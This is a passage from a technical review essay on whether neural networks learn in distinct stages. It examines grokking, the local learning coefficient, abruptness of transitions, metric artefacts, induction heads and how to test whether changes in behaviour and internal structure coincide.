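These networks were small and their tasks artificial. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change in a transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on roughly 10 billion tokens of web text. They examined the model's embeddings for the tokens 0 to 999, which are the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. They measured how strongly the embeddings repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and whether a simple classifier could use them to identify remainders after division by the same numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier eventually scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10.

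Both measures rose smoothly throughout training. Fu and colleagues contrast this with grokking, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because the rotation mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' network also grew gradually. The language model may have shown no jump because it went through its text only once, which gave it less opportunity to memorise answers that could hide a better solution. When the researchers used the same training algorithm to train the same kind of model directly on sums of numbers up to 999, it grokked with one seed and never generalised with another.

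Fu and colleagues also found that a regular pattern in the embeddings is weak evidence of a mechanism. An LSTM, an older type of network, developed stronger periodic patterns than the transformer, but the classifier did no better than chance on its embeddings. Even the raw frequencies of numbers in the text had the same periods. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from such patterns. The criticism is weaker against the modular addition result, which also rests on removing the frequencies and measuring how much worse the model performs. It applies equally to Fu and colleagues' own growth curves, which show when information became readable but not how the model used it.

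### What a change in the LLC can show

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) "reflect qualitative changes in the model". The LLC measures complexity, so two different mechanisms can have the same LLC if they are equally complex.

Suppose a network predicts u·A + v·B from two features A and B that are always equal in the training data, and the correct answer is A. The loss is proportional to (u + v − 1)², so it is zero everywhere on the line u + v = 1. The LLC is 1/2 everywhere on this line, for the same reason as in the earlier example with loss (w₁ + w₂)². A network could drift along the line from u = 1 and v = 0, where it uses only A, to u = 0 and v = 1, where it uses only B. Its mechanism would change completely, and so would its answers whenever A and B differ, but the loss and the LLC would stay the same.

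The LLC can also change when the rule stays the same. For example, an unneeded unit might have one incoming weight u and two outgoing weights v₁ and v₂, and its unwanted effect might add u²(v₁² + v₂²) to the loss. Training can silence the unit by setting u to 0 or by setting both outgoing weights to 0. The network's outputs are the same either way, but the first solution constrains one parameter and adds 1/2 to the LLC, while the second constrains two and adds 1.

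Hoogland and colleagues did not rely on the LLC alone. They also looked for changes in behaviour and structure in each stage. A plateau in the LLC, or a rise or fall between plateaus, is by itself only a reason to look for a change of kind.

### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct test is to disable a mechanism at several checkpoints on both sides of a proposed boundary. For the language model's boundary at step 8,500, researchers could disable the heads that become induction heads and measure how much predictions in repeated text get worse. If the model has adopted a new mechanism, disabling these heads should do little harm well before the boundary and a lot of harm after it. Disabling whatever produced the earlier predictions should show the reverse pattern. If disabling either mechanism does harm on both sides, and only the proportions differ, the new mechanism has outweighed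 the old one without replacing it. Telling these outcomes apart requires closely spaced checkpoints.

Swapping parts between checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues did, can show which part is responsible for a change. A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one. Edelman and colleagues point out that a second layer close to its final state can still attend very differently if the first layer is different, so parts from two checkpoints may fail together only because they have not adjusted to each other. Researchers would therefore need to compare swaps across the boundary with swaps within one stage, using checkpoints whose parameters differ by about as much. If the swaps within a stage do just as much damage, failed swaps across the boundary are not evidence of a change of kind.

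## How abrupt are the changes?

Changes of kind and changes of degree can each be fast or slow, so abruptness needs its own test. One simple measure is the duration of the transition divided by the time from the start of training to the end of the transition. If the ratio is close to 1, the change took up nearly all of that time. If it is below 1/2, the transition was shorter than the wait before it.

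### The ratio in deep and shallow networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived this ratio in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* for networks simple enough to solve exactly. Their deep linear network passes signals through two layers of connections and does nothing else to them. It learns which properties go with which items, for example that a canary can fly.

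A standard matrix decomposition splits the training data into separate patterns, called modes. One mode might distinguish animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. Each mode has a strength s in the data. The network's own strength for that mode, a, starts near zero and grows toward s:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the time scale. As with the two connections in a row described earlier, the result is an S-shaped curve. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to get from a₀ to a:

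t = (τ/2s) · ln[ a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a)) ]

Suppose the transition is the rise from 5% to 95% of s, which takes (τ/s) · ln 19. Dividing by the time from the start to 95% gives

ratio = 2 ln 19 / ( ln 19 + ln(s/a₀ − 1) )

The ratio tends to 0 as the starting strength shrinks, which is why Saxe and colleagues say deep networks can have stage-like transitions, but the ratio falls very slowly.

| Starting strength as a share of s | Ratio |
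|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.60 |
| 1/6,860 | 0.50 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.35 |
| 1/1,000,000,000,000 | 0.19 |

A ratio of 0.1 would require a starting share of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Depth alone therefore makes transitions only moderately abrupt, unless the mode's starting share is almost zero.

A shallow network has only one layer of connections, whose strength b follows db/dt = (s − b)/τ. It learns fastest at the start, so there is no initial delay. With the same thresholds, the ratio is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the thresholds move closer to 0% and 100%.

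Take two modes with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at 0.001, and let τ = 1.

| Network | Strength of mode | Reaches 5% at | Reaches 95% at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 3 | 0.84 | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| Deep | 1 | 1.98 | 4.93 | 0.60 |
| Shallow | 3 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.98 |
| Shallow | 1 | 0.05 | 2.99 | 0.98 |

The deep network finishes learning the stronger mode before it noticeably begins learning the weaker one, while the shallow network learns both at once. If the stronger mode's strength were only 2, the deep network would not reach 95% of it until time 2.64, and the two transitions would overlap.

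Between transitions, a deep network can make errors that it did not make at the start. In one of Saxe and colleagues' examples, the network increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly while it is learning what animals have in common. The prediction fades once the network has learned to tell fish from birds. Saxe and colleagues proved that errors never grow and then fade in this way in a shallow network.

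The solution assumes slow learning and small, roughly balanced starting weights. It does not apply to a network that has already learned a lot, such as a pretrained language model that is being trained further.

The same ratio gives rough figures for some of the transitions described earlier.

| Change | Began around | Ended around | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation mechanism in the modular addition network | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 14,000 | 0.90 |
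| Fall in that network's loss on new pairs | Epoch 9,400 | Epoch 14,000 | 0.33 |
| Induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model | Step 8,500 | Step 17,000 | 0.50 |

The last two ratios may be too high, since each change may have taken only part of the period. But the first two come from the same training run, and one indicates a gradual change while the other indicates a fairly abrupt one, so how abrupt a transition appears depends on what was measured.

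### How the choice of metric can create a jump

Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, its score is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the model's accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, it still gets only about 11% of answers right. A smaller rise, from 0.80 to 0.99, increases that share to 90%. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired the skill.

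Researchers had reported that some abilities appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps disappear under continuous metrics. They were discussing models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

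Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reply in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that the metric cannot fully explain the abrupt changes. They note that by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the benchmark tasks with the sharpest breakthroughs remained abrupt. They also trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. The runs still formed two groups when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's predictions.

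So trained networks can differ sharply even on a continuous metric. But Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, so their result does not show how quickly any model changed during training.

Even the probability of a single token can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model initially gives the right token a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the log odds of that token then rise by the same amount at every step. The probability follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in a deep linear network, and the ratio is 0.43. A probability that stays near zero and then rises sharply is evidence that learning sped up only if the ratio is well below 0.43.

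Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, report an extreme case. They gave SmolLM-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model, further training on ten sentences whose last word has a near-synonym. In one sentence, the correct word was "longing" and the near-synonym was "yearning". A score comparing the two words barely moved until step 9 and then jumped by 0.686 in one step. The gap between the two words' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) had been growing by about 0.01 per step, and it grew by 0.009 at the jump. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni conclude that the jump exists only in the conversion to probabilities.

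Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's numbers do not support such a clean contrast. The probability of "longing" rose from about 0.5 to about 0.95 in that step, which multiplies its odds by 19. Its actual logit must therefore have risen by at least ln 19 (about 2.9) relative to the logit of at least one other token. The logits they plotted came from embeddings rescaled to a length of 1, so the plot omits part of what determines the model's output.

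The figure of 0.686 is also hard to interpret. Under the published formula, the score for this pair cannot exceed about 0.53, yet it supposedly reached 0.95. It may instead be a difference between two probabilities.

The researchers also repeated the training with the embeddings frozen. The sharp jumps disappeared in SmolLM-360M and GPT-2-medium but remained for all ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which they could not explain. Some also occurred in Pythia-70M. Jumps can therefore occur without the embeddings changing, although they could reflect a sudden change elsewhere in the network.

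### How the choice of clock matters

Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, which affects how abrupt a change looks because every doubling of the step count takes up the same width. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, which is about 17 doublings from step 1. A change that lasted from step 17,875 to the end would look fairly sudden because it would span only three doublings, or 18% of the axis, even though it took up seven eighths of the steps. A change over the first 128 steps would cover 41% of the axis and look slow, but it would take less than 0.1% of the run.

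Counting steps can also distort how abrupt a change looks, because some steps change the network more than others. Many training runs start with a warm-up period in which the learning rate rises from zero. If it rises linearly, the steps from 256 to 512 make up half of the first 512 steps but account for three quarters of the learning rate summed over them. In Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's experiments, the score for the word "purpose" rose gradually at one learning rate and jumped at a rate 50% higher.

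Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a transition on a linear axis in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds. At checkpoints over 600 steps (which they also call epochs), they had it generate text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

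The loss curve was smooth, but several other curves bent sharply between steps 230 and 250. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then collapsed. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to about 2.5 in the same part of training. If the transition lasted from step 230 to 250, the ratio is 0.08, which is very abrupt. But growth in the number of different correct words sped up between steps 250 and 400, and the ratio for that period is 0.38.

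Hong and Hong argue that this was a real reorganisation because several independent measures changed together. For one measure, they divided the generated text into 21-word windows, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio is close to 1 for rare, independent events. Hong and Hong took a lower value as a sign that the model was using correct words in a regular, structured way.

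Most of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, regardless of the words around it. The mean count of correct words is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the measure equals 1 − q. It falls as the model gets more words right, even if there is no new structure. For incorrect words it equals q, which rises toward 1. Hong and Hong call this exchange a "dispersion flip". Another of their measures, which compares the whole distribution of counts with the one expected from rare, independent events, would also depend only on q, so the measures are less independent than they seem. A steady rise in q would not explain the brief return toward 1 that Hong and Hong saw at the transition, but a temporary fall in the share of correct words might.

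The metric argument applies here too. A word counted as correct only if every character was right, and the model usually generated the most probable character. When there is only one alternative, a character whose probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51 can go from never appearing to always appearing. The text that Hong and Hong measured can therefore change abruptly when the model's predictions change only slightly, even though they call their measures continuous.

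### Plateaus and sudden drops in the loss

The best evidence of abrupt change comes from tasks where the loss itself stays level for a long time and then drops. Pulkit Gopalani and Wei Hu studied such tasks in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gopalani and Hu found that the plateau lasts until a transformer learns which positions to attend to, and that pushing its attention toward the right positions ends the plateau sooner.

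Baherwani and colleagues tested this idea on a task where they knew the right positions. The input was 16 bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity (odd or even) of three particular input bits. The loss of a one-layer transformer fell in a series of jumps, and the network learned one output bit at each jump. During one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention roughly evenly to concentrating on the relevant input bits. The ratio for this jump is at most 0.17.

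When the researchers added a bias toward the relevant positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it. The long delay without the bias therefore came mostly from searching for the right positions, since the calculation itself was easy to learn.

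In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows got longer, the plateau lengthened and the fall became more abrupt, although the kind of rule to be learned stayed the same. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added the bias, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

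The network had to learn the same kind of rule in every case, and whether it seemed to learn gradually or suddenly depended on how hard the relevant cells were to find. This makes it harder to treat abruptness as a sign of a special kind of change.

Baherwani and colleagues also looked at Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. The prompts tested simple skills, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, at different times for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string.

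This answers Schaeffer and colleagues on training time better than Zhao and colleagues' result does, because it follows a continuous quantity through individual runs. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. If a probability rose from below 5% to above 95% between two checkpoints after step 20,000, the ratio would be below 0.05, far less than steady growth in the log odds would produce.

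But each of these curves describes a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues used several prompts for the same copying task, the jumps came at different times, so average performance on the task would improve more gradually. The prompts did seem to rely on some of the same attention heads. In Pythia-410M, the researchers listed the 16 heads that contributed most to each jump, and the lists for different prompts had about six heads in common on average, far more than expected by chance. The researchers suggest that the model may learn a procedure all at once but learn to apply it to different prompts at different times. If so, a jump on one prompt does not show when the model learned the procedure.

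### Catastrophe flags in modern networks

A fast but continuous change can look like a true jump, so psychologists also looked for other catastrophe flags. In modern networks, bimodality has the best evidence, mainly because researchers can train the same network with many seeds.

Besides addition, Zhao and colleagues studied a grammar task in which small transformers turned statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. On test sentences where the rules disagreed, a network that always used the structural rule would score 100%, and one that always used word order would score 0%. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores clustered around 70%, so these networks used neither rule consistently.

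The six-layer result resembles the balance scale studies, where the pattern of answers showed which rule a child was using. But continuous transitions can also produce bimodal scores. Suppose every network improves smoothly over 1,000 steps, but the starting times are spread evenly over 10,000 steps. In the middle of that period, only about 10% of the networks would be partway through the improvement, and the rest would score either low or high.

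Zhao and colleagues' low-scoring runs, by contrast, were probably not just late, since the researchers trained the addition networks until these had mastered the training data and the grammar networks for 600,000 steps. Their result is therefore good evidence that networks can settle into distinct solutions, but weaker evidence that any network moves suddenly from one to another.

Zhao and colleagues also found that gradual changes in the chance of success can look sudden. As they made the addition networks larger, the share of runs that learned to add longer numbers mostly rose steadily, but the most common score jumped from low to high once successful runs became the larger group. During training, averaging over runs can instead hide sudden jumps, just as averaging over skills does in the quantization model. Researchers therefore need to examine individual runs to tell whether a change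 was abrupt.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing for divergence, where learners that start out almost alike end up at different levels. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, and randomised only its last attention layer and its output layer. They then retrained it with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data was multiple-choice, one group of runs scored close to 0% on the questions and another scored 25% or more. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the main difference was whether a model had learned to give an answer in the required form. The runs also didn't start out almost alike, because the randomised layers differed completely between them. A stricter test would be to train several copies of one network, with very slightly different parameters, on the same data in the same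 order.

The peak in Hong and Hong's count of different incorrect words looks a little like anomalous variance, in which behaviour becomes more variable near a transition. But a model that is starting to produce longer words will make more kinds of mistakes whether or not it is near a transition.

Critical slowing down means that a system takes unusually long to recover from a disturbance. It is easy to confuse with an ordinary plateau, where the network makes little progress. In a deep linear network, a disturbance during the early plateau would not fade. If a mode's strength were doubled from 0.001 to 0.002, it would keep growing from there, and with s = 1 and τ = 1 the transition would come about 0.35 earlier. In the cusp model, the system would return to its old state, but more and more slowly as the jump approached. Researchers could tell the two apart by slightly altering a network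 at several points on a plateau and continuing to train it.

None of the studies by Zhao, Baherwani, Prakash or Hong and their colleagues included such a test, or tested for hysteresis or divergence of linear response (an unusually large reaction to a small disturbance). Hong and Hong leave hysteresis and critical slowing down to future work. They credit Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel with demonstrating hysteresis in a theoretical study of grokking in a two-layer network, which would be much simpler than a language model.

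Zhao and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment could be adapted to test for hysteresis. They trained a separate set of models on each mixture of data, so they could not see whether a model's history mattered. Researchers could train one model while slowly raising the share of multiple-choice questions from 5% to 20% and then lowering it back to 5%. If the model started to answer properly at 12% but kept doing so until the share fell to 7%, that would look like hysteresis.

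The gap could also be a delay, because a network needs time to learn and forget. Repeating the experiment with the share changing half as fast, and then even more slowly, would help to distinguish the two explanations. The gap should shrink toward zero if it is caused by delay, but remain if it is caused by two stable states.

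## Do behaviours and internal structures change together?

A network can suddenly get better at one thing while everything else about it stays the same, so showing that changes happen together requires separate evidence. Studies of training make two claims about this. One is that several behaviours change at once, for example that a model improves at grammar, arithmetic and copying in the same few hundred steps. The other is that a behaviour changes when the mechanism behind it forms. The first claim must be true for a network to have general stages. The second could be true even if every skill developed separately, since any skill depends on the mechanism that produces it. The best-known evidence concerns induction heads, and most of it supports only the second claim.

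### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic through one training run each. The smallest had a single layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models had only attention layers, which made them easier to analyse.

The researchers measured in-context learning by the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the measure that Hoogland and colleagues later used. To find induction heads, they gave each model a series of random tokens that then repeated. Because the tokens were random, ordinary knowledge of language was no help. A head's prefix-matching score was the share of its attention that went to the token that had followed the current token last time, which is the token an induction head should attend to.

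In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss fell more steeply for a while, which left a small bump in the curve. The researchers also tracked the loss on 10,000 individual tokens and found that the overall pattern of improvement changed direction. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

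Three of the four measurements that changed together come from the model's losses on text. Olsson and colleagues also chose the window by looking at where the in-context learning score changed fastest. The four measurements therefore amount to two separate observations, that induction heads formed and that predictions late in a passage improved.

Changes in the predictions of individual tokens suggest that the models learned a single new skill, copying, with widespread effects. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Ordinary text contains so much repetition that learning to copy can affect the average loss without any other skill changing.

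A shared training schedule could also make unrelated things change together. In the small models, the learning rate rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the transition came at about 1 to 3 billion. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer models had the same schedule but no transition.

Olsson and colleagues then tried to move the transition. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a key, a list of numbers that stands for each earlier position. In a "smeared key" model, the key for position j also contains some of the key for the position before it:

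new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. A single head can now find positions whose previous token matches the current one, without help from a head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence than the curves coinciding, because the researchers changed how easily the mechanism could form and the behaviour changed with it.

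They also removed heads from the small models. In those with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared along with the induction heads. They rated their own evidence like this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with other layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
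| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The large models had no removal experiments and only about 15 checkpoints each, at step counts that doubled each time. One checkpoint came at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later. At most one therefore fell inside the window, and two changes a billion tokens apart could have looked simultaneous.

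Olsson and colleagues also considered a shared cause. The model might learn at this point in training to combine heads from different layers in general, and induction heads might be only one of the results. This alternative would support the real-stages view more strongly than their main hypothesis would, because several mechanisms would then appear together.

### Later tests of the link

"In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, where a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose the loss-based measure because it was more general. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

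They studied induction heads alongside function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task. To find function vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The two kinds of head hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both.

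Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling function vector heads seriously harmed performance. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the top function vector heads stayed intact. The loss-based measure, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

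This is partly because the score is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. If disabling some heads raises the loss by a at the 50th token and by b at the 500th, the score changes by b − a, so heads that help equally at both positions don't affect it, however useful they are. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in three models. After the first few tokens, the harm from disabling function vector heads largely levelled off, while the harm from disabling induction heads kept growing with position. In all three models, few-shot learning again depended more on function vector heads.

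Olsson and colleagues' finding that behaviour and structure change together still holds for the behaviour they measured, but it does not extend to few-shot learning in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads form significantly earlier in training than function vector heads, and that many function vector heads start out as induction heads. The two abilities, both called in-context learning, therefore probably develop at different times.

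For plain copying, the behaviour and the internal structure change at nearly the same time. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined public checkpoints of Pythia models. After 1.07 billion tokens, repetition in random text lowered the models' loss by only 0.022, and the highest induction score was 0.019 out of 1. By the next checkpoint examined, repetition lowered the loss by 9.7 and the highest score was 0.93. However, one part of the mechanism, the previous-token head, had begun to form earlier.

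Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the structure is enough to produce the behaviour. They took the 16 heads that contributed most to a jump in a Pythia model's performance and imposed their later attention patterns on the checkpoint just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, although choosing the heads by their effects makes the result look a little stronger than it is. The rest of the earlier model must already have been able to use those patterns, so the skill did not require the whole network to reorganise.

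### Grammar appears after its structure

As in modular addition, a mechanism can form noticeably before the behaviour that depends on it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examines this in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words. In "the dog chased a small cat", one head might link "small" with "cat" and another "chased" with "cat".

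The researchers measured this structure by picking the best attention head for each type of grammatical relation and counting how often the word with the most attention was the right one. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. In one pair, the model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the version ending in "himself".

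They located the break in each curve f at the step t where it accelerated most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. In all three of their runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared at the start of this drop, and the break in BLiMP accuracy came later in the same drop. The lag was therefore no more than about 10,000 steps. The sudden changes remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and when they measured progress by how far the parameters had moved instead of by steps.

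A lag alone does not show that the grammar depended on the structure, so they also interfered with training. They added a term to the loss:

total loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Usual loss | BLiMP accuracy |
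|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither break clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is a little strong, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, which would give an accuracy of 0.50. After 300,000 steps it kept about half, with an accuracy of 0.62 against 0.75. The structure clearly matters, but the model can learn a good deal of grammar without much of it. The researchers also acknowledge that the penalty may have harmed something closely related to the structure.

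Promoting the structure did not improve grammatical ability either. BLiMP accuracy stayed at 0.74, and across 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not predict grammatical ability. Perhaps the structure only has to reach some threshold, since in the models with promoted structure, the break in BLiMP accuracy came before the structure had stopped growing.

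This study also has some of the better evidence that many behaviours change together. When the structure appeared, BERT's scores jumped on most of the language tasks the researchers fine-tuned it on, and its scores on most BLiMP tests improved at the later break. But scores on some BLiMP tests fell when the structure appeared. The model also got better at filling in a word from its neighbours, apparently at the same time for short and long contexts. When the researchers suppressed the structure, these abilities improved one after another, starting with the longest contexts. They point out that these changes came earlier in training, when checkpoints were closer together, so the normal model's improvements may only have looked simultaneous.

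Fact learning may follow a similar pattern to grammar learning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention circuits for recalling facts form while performance is still on a plateau, before it improves rapidly. A stage theory can allow for such lags, but its proponents must then specify in advance how long they may be, because otherwise almost any two changes would count as concurrent.

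### Skills that start together and finish apart

Children's language is a natural place to look for several behaviours changing together. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) compared it with the training of language models. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, with different seeds and tested each one every 100 steps. Most of the 96 tests checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a matching incorrect one. By the end of training, all the models scored above chance on 64 of the tests.

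The researchers counted a skill as acquired at the step when a model reached 90% of its final accuracy on it. Models trained from different seeds acquired the skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.743 between the rankings from pairs of models. But accuracy started to rise almost at once, whether the models acquired a skill early, in the middle or late, and 95% of the tests showed improvement within the first 300 steps. Evanson and colleagues call this parallel learning. In sequential learning, a harder skill would begin to develop only after the model had mastered an easier one.

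For the children, Evanson and colleagues used an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 to 71 months, which had proposed three stages. They chose one ability from each stage: simple sentences, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses. They matched each ability to a test of whether the model made the verb agree with its subject. Of the 48 models, 46 mastered the three in the same order as the children, when chance would give about eight. Even so, the models improved on all three from the start. A shared order of mastery is therefore compatible with skills that develop side by side, as they would on the continuous view.

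One weakness in the evidence for parallel learning is that a small early rise on many tests could come from something much simpler than grammar. Early in training, the models developed a preference for plural verbs, which raised accuracy on sentences that needed a plural and lowered it on those that needed a singular. On the relative-clause test, the models never got above chance when a noun between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in number. They had apparently learned to match the verb to the nearest noun, so this test provides little evidence about when they learned the grammar. Individual results were also noisy, and the researchers plotted averages over groups of tests, which can make separate jumps look like steady progress.

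Other models show a similar spread within one area of grammar. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the activity in its middle layers changed markedly over the same period. A smaller bend at 1 billion tokens suggests that the model learned irregular plurals before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause. Training data increased thirtyfold over the whole period, so these changes could have happened at different times within it.

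### Two skills behind one curve

The LLC may not settle the question, even though it describes the whole network, and a small experiment with modular arithmetic shows why. One researcher trained a one-layer transformer to add and multiply numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set always had 16,900 problems, but the share of additions varied from 30% to 70% between runs. The network grokked the two operations at different times, depending on the mixture, and the researcher expected the LLC to show a separate stage for each.

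The LLC rose while the network memorised the training problems, then declined only once as the network learned to generalise. The decline started earlier when the mixture was more uneven, but the shape of the curve was otherwise much the same. The experiment shows that a single decline in the LLC is not evidence that a network learned two skills at the same time. It does not prove that the LLC cannot detect separate skills, because sudden spikes in the loss made the estimates noisy.

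Overlap alone could produce this result. Suppose two skills each contribute an equal S-shaped fall to a global curve, and each fall takes 1,000 steps to go from 5% to 95% complete. If the midpoints are 400 steps apart, the global curve's fall speeds up once and slows down once, as it would with a single change. A second period of rapid fall appears only when the midpoints are more than about 450 steps apart, and with noise they would have to be further apart for it to be visible.

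A related problem is that changes in the same LLC stage may not happen close together. Stage LM4 in Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model lasted 8,500 steps, so two changes in that row of the table could be thousands of steps apart.

### What a test of concurrence needs

A proper test starts by finding a separate change point for each behaviour, using the same method each time. Researchers have defined the change point in several ways. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three connected straight lines to a curve and takes the first bend. Earlier studies used the steepest slope or the first step above a threshold. For example, an S-shaped curve that rises from 5% to 95% between steps 8,000 and 12,000 crosses 10% at about step 8,500, accelerates most at about 9,100 and is steepest at 10,000. Two behaviours with identical curves would seem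 to change 1,500 steps apart if researchers used the 10% threshold for one and the steepest slope for the other.

Each change point also needs a margin of error. Researchers can resample the test questions many times, find the change point again each time and see how much it moves. The margin can't be smaller than the gap between checkpoints.

The last ingredient is a comparison with chance. Suppose K change points fall independently and evenly over a period, and r is the width of a window as a share of that period. The probability that all of them fit into some window of that width is

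K · r^(K−1) − (K − 1) · r^K

The answer depends heavily on the period in which one assumes the changes could happen. In the table below, all the changes fall within a window that covers 10% of the run. The right-hand column assumes that changes of this kind happen only in the first fifth of training, so the same window covers half of that period.

| Number of changes | Probability if they could come at any time | Probability if they all come in the first fifth |
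|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.19 |

Four changes close together look remarkable if changes are equally likely at any point in training, but ordinary if changes are concentrated early. The second assumption is often closer to the truth, because networks learn so much early on.

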